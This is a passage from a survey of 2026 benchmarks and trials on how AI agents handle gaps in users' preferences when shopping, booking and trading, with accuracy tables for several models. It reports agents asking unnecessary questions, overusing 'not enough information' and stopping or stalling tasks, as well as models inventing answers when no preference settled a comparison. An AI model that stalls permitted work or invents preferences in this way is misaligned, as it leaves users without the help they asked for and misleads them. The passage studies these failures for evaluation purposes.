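| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

By its own account, Claude found every chain of preferences connecting two items but made up an answer whenever no chain existed. It usually compared how many other items each one beat or lost to. This is like concluding that someone prefers tea to coffee because she has named more drinks she ranks below tea than below coffee. Gemini sometimes assumed the question contained a typo.

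GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b made the opposite mistake. They stopped searching too soon and wrongly reported that the items were incomparable. Their high scores on unsettled pairs are therefore misleading, since a program that always answered "incomparable" would score 100 percent on them. Both models found the shortest chains every time, so they seem to interpret the task correctly but lose track in a dense set of preferences.

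The "not enough information" option fixed the problem of invented preferences, but it also led Claude to stop reporting many preferences that it had previously found. An agent that behaved this way would ask its user about things she had already told it. Ordinary software can search for chains quickly and without mistakes, so a designer could leave the search to a program and use the language model only to turn the user's remarks into stated preferences.

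### Acting without asking

A gap doesn't call for a question if one option is necessarily optimal. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether models can tell when this is so. The model had to choose one of these steps:

- Act, if some option is best under every completion.
- Ask, if every completion has a best option but no option is best under all of them.
- Relax, meaning propose the cheapest permitted change to the requirements, if no option meets them.

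Suppose a group is choosing a flat, and the model doesn't know how one member ranks two of the flats. If the same flat wins either way, the model should choose it. If the winner depends on the missing comparison, the model should ask that member. If no flat meets both the budget and the limit on commuting time, no answer about preferences will help, and the model should propose changing one of the limits.

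Li and colleagues wrote 4,320 tasks about choosing flats, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups of people. Each group of six tasks contained three pairs: one about a missing preference, one about an unstated group objective and one about the requirements. In each pair, the model should act in one task and either ask a question or relax the requirements in the other. A program computed the correct answers, so no language model judged the results.

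GPT-6 Astra chose the right step in 92.57 percent of tasks and got all six tasks right in 65 percent of groups. This gap is roughly what independent errors would produce, since six independent answers, each with a 92.57 percent chance of being right, would all be right about 63 percent of the time.

Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 both made most of their errors on tasks where they should simply have acted. These tasks account for 303 of Astra's 321 errors and 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551. Astra was wrong in 14 percent of them, but in under 1 percent of the tasks where it should have asked or relaxed. An unnecessary question usually does less harm than a wrong purchase, but the scoring counts them equally. For a shopping agent, Astra's record is therefore somewhat better than its accuracy suggests.

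Astra was also good at using the answers it got. In a follow-up with 540 tasks that required a question or a change, it went on to make a correct final choice 99 percent of the time.

### How the answer format changes the decision

Astra correctly chose to relax in all 720 tasks that required it, but every one of those answers failed a content check because the resulting choice wasn't in the field the checker read. This was at least partly a fault in the test, since the original prompts didn't always make clear what a complete answer should contain.

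Clearer instructions changed the models' decisions as well as the format of their answers. Li and colleagues wrote another 540 pairs in which the two tasks shared features that might otherwise give the answer away, such as the list of possible objectives. Astra got both tasks right in 76.67 percent of pairs with the original instructions, and in 98.33 percent with instructions that listed the permitted decisions and specified what each answer had to include.

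The gain was much smaller on pairs from the main set of tasks. On those pairs, the researchers also tried asking for evidence, such as the best option under each completion of the preferences.

| Both tasks in a pair correct | Original instructions | Explicit format | Explicit format and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |
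| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |

Asking for evidence probably helps because it makes the model compare the choices that follow from different completions of the user's preferences. If every completion leads to the same flat, the model doesn't need to ask a question. Designers can easily add such an instruction.

Other prompt changes helped less reliably. Reminding the model that it could ask or relax made little difference once the format was explicit. Offering four ready-made answers helped Astra and Gemini but reduced Claude's success on pairs from 82 to 67 percent.

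### Users who have to learn first

Even a good question doesn't help if the user can't answer it. Saracay and colleagues first measured how often this happens among 25 people shopping for a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They could then state a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after an explanation.

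The CoShop benchmark has 300 simulated users who shop for clothes, films or books. Each represents a real customer, and the agent's target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, relying only on the preferences she has formed so far. The agent succeeds if she picks the target item.

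| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The stronger models had more trouble learning a user's preferences through conversation than searching the catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94 percent of the time when it received all of a user's preferences at the start, compared with 28 percent when it had to converse with the user. GPT-5.2 also averaged 28 percent in conversation. It reached 57 percent with users who could answer any question, so part of its trouble was not finding out enough even from people who knew what they wanted.

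Users also learned too little from the conversations. With every model and product, they had on average formed no more than 54 percent of the preferences that mattered by the end. The agents asked questions and showed examples but didn't volunteer explanations of technical features, even though their instructions summarised the theory that users might need such explanations. When they showed an example, they often described only the features the user had already mentioned. GPT-5.2 ended 37 percent of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm something the user had already made clear.

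Replacing the agent's descriptions during the conversation with full catalogue entries raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success from 36 to 46 percent. Giving agents the user's past ratings did not help.

Another test supports returning a shortlist rather than choosing for the user. When simulated users had complete item descriptions and all of their own preferences, they picked the right item from the five shortlisted items more often than the agents had ranked it first.

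### Why do the failures differ?

The models guessed when Hosseini and colleagues asked about bundles, asked too much in Li and colleagues' puzzles, and relied in CoShop on questions that users often couldn't answer. Differences between models may explain some of this. The four that guessed about bundles all date from 2025, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 are newer. The puzzles don't show whether newer models still judge a bundle by its best item. But a single model can make both kinds of mistake. GPT-5.2 chose between bundles 83 percent of the time when the comparison was unsettled, and missed 83 percent of the long chains that settled a comparison.

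The prompts explain part of the difference. In the puzzles, asking was a permitted answer, but in the open questions about preferences, the models weren't told that an answer might be unknown. Once "not enough information" was an option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 overused it, much as Claude Sonnet 5 asked too readily in the puzzles.

The task matters at least as much. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated iPhone and gave them a record of 3,051 things its owner had done. The 130 requests left out details, as in "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". An agent could find the restaurant in the record, but had to ask about the time and the number of guests. Claude Opus 5 did best, but it asked about only 44 percent of the details that only the user could supply, and fully completed 48 percent of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which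 both intervened unnecessarily in the puzzles, asked about 26 and 24 percent.

An agent may overlook a missing preference more easily while operating an app. A booking form often has a time already filled in, and the agent can press the next button without noticing that it has made a choice. When Ning and colleagues added a separate stage for questions, the agents asked about more of the missing details, but a larger share of their questions were unnecessary.

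*PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that operate computers. On requests for information, where users left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra (23 percent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12 percent) asked a question in more than 5 percent of cases. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 53 percent were about something the user had already stated, and only 24 percent were about something the user had left out.

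An agent can ask too few questions and still ask the wrong ones, because it has to judge which missing facts would change its decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) tested this with 43 planning tasks in which another person held facts that the agent lacked. In one task, the agent planned rides for two vehicles. Learning that the first had to return by 10:00 changed the best plan, but learning that the second had to return by 10:40 did not. The study used minimax regret to measure how much each fact mattered. Four models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of similar facts that did not. They seem to have asked about whatever sounded important, giving little weight to whether it would change the plan. Value-of-information methods calculate that effect before asking.

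Telling a model to think about its uncertainty doesn't reliably teach it when to ask the user. In *ACCORD* (2026), five models shopped and booked travel for simulated users, with and without an instruction to decide at every step whether to raise an uncertainty. The instruction didn't consistently help, and it made Llama 3.1 70B ask so many questions that it completed only 23 percent of its travel tasks, compared with 96 percent without the instruction. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30 percent of the time.

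*ACCORD* also supports CoShop's finding about preferences that users haven't formed yet. In the shopping tasks, agents scored between 0.71 and 0.84 out of 1 on firm preferences that the user had not mentioned, but between 0.09 and 0.30 on preferences that she formed only when the agent brought up a particular feature.

### What simulated users leave out

Most of these results come from simulated users, which are more forthcoming than real ones. Tang and colleagues ran 79 sessions in which 19 people played the user, who had facts the agent lacked. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of a standard simulated user's replies.

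Testing with a simulated user instead of people can make an agent look worse or better. On the same 22 tasks, 49 percent of one model's first plans were unworkable with the simulated user, compared with 33 percent with people. After corrections, the figures were 6 and 8 percent. *ConvApparel* (2026) also reports a significant gap in realism for every simulated shopper it covers.

CoShop's simulated users are unrealistic in a different way. Saracay and colleagues inferred from purchase and rating records which features each user could discuss. As a result, every simulated reader needs an explanation before she can have a preference about a book's author, and every simulated film viewer must see an example before she can say whether she wants martial arts. Most real people could answer either question immediately. The scoring also accepts only one item, though a real shopper might be just as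 happy with another.

The puzzles simplify the gaps in users' preferences. In the tasks on missing preferences, Li and colleagues hid a single comparison between two neighbouring items, which leaves two completions to check. The partial order on the four flights has twelve completions, and a real user's notes would leave far more.

A more serious limitation is that these tests nearly always treat a gap in the user's preferences as missing information. The simulated user knows the answer, or will know it after an example or explanation. None of the tests covers a user who has compared flights A and B carefully and still can't rank them. In the puzzles, when a comparison matters, the correct response is always to ask about it, and the model then receives an answer. If the user replied that she couldn't say, the benchmark would define no correct next step. Hosseini and colleagues do reward a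 model for recognising that the user's preferences don't decide between the options, but they don't test what it would then do for the user.

### Agents that traded for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then bargained with one another without checking back with their users, an arrangement Anthropic doesn't recommend for real use. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

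Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service, but their satisfaction is weak evidence that the agents served them well. In two parallel markets that didn't lead to real exchanges, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Across all the markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People still rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had each model once preferred what Haiku had got them.

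One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had apparently judged his taste well, but how much he wanted a snowboard depended on whether he had one. A CP-net could record that condition, and the agent could probably have discovered it by asking one question before the purchase.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) found that people can also gain less by keeping control. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each of three games. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate traded for the player. More participants preferred the advisor (44 percent) than the delegate (19 percent), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains. The AI's proposals were better than people's own in every game, but players with an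 advisor or coach often changed or ignored them.

This seems to count against asking users to approve each deal, but the experimenters had assigned every player a value for each colour of chip, so the preferences were complete before the game began. Players who overruled the AI couldn't tell it anything new about their own tastes, whereas someone who overrules an agent booking her flight may be telling it about a preference for the first time.
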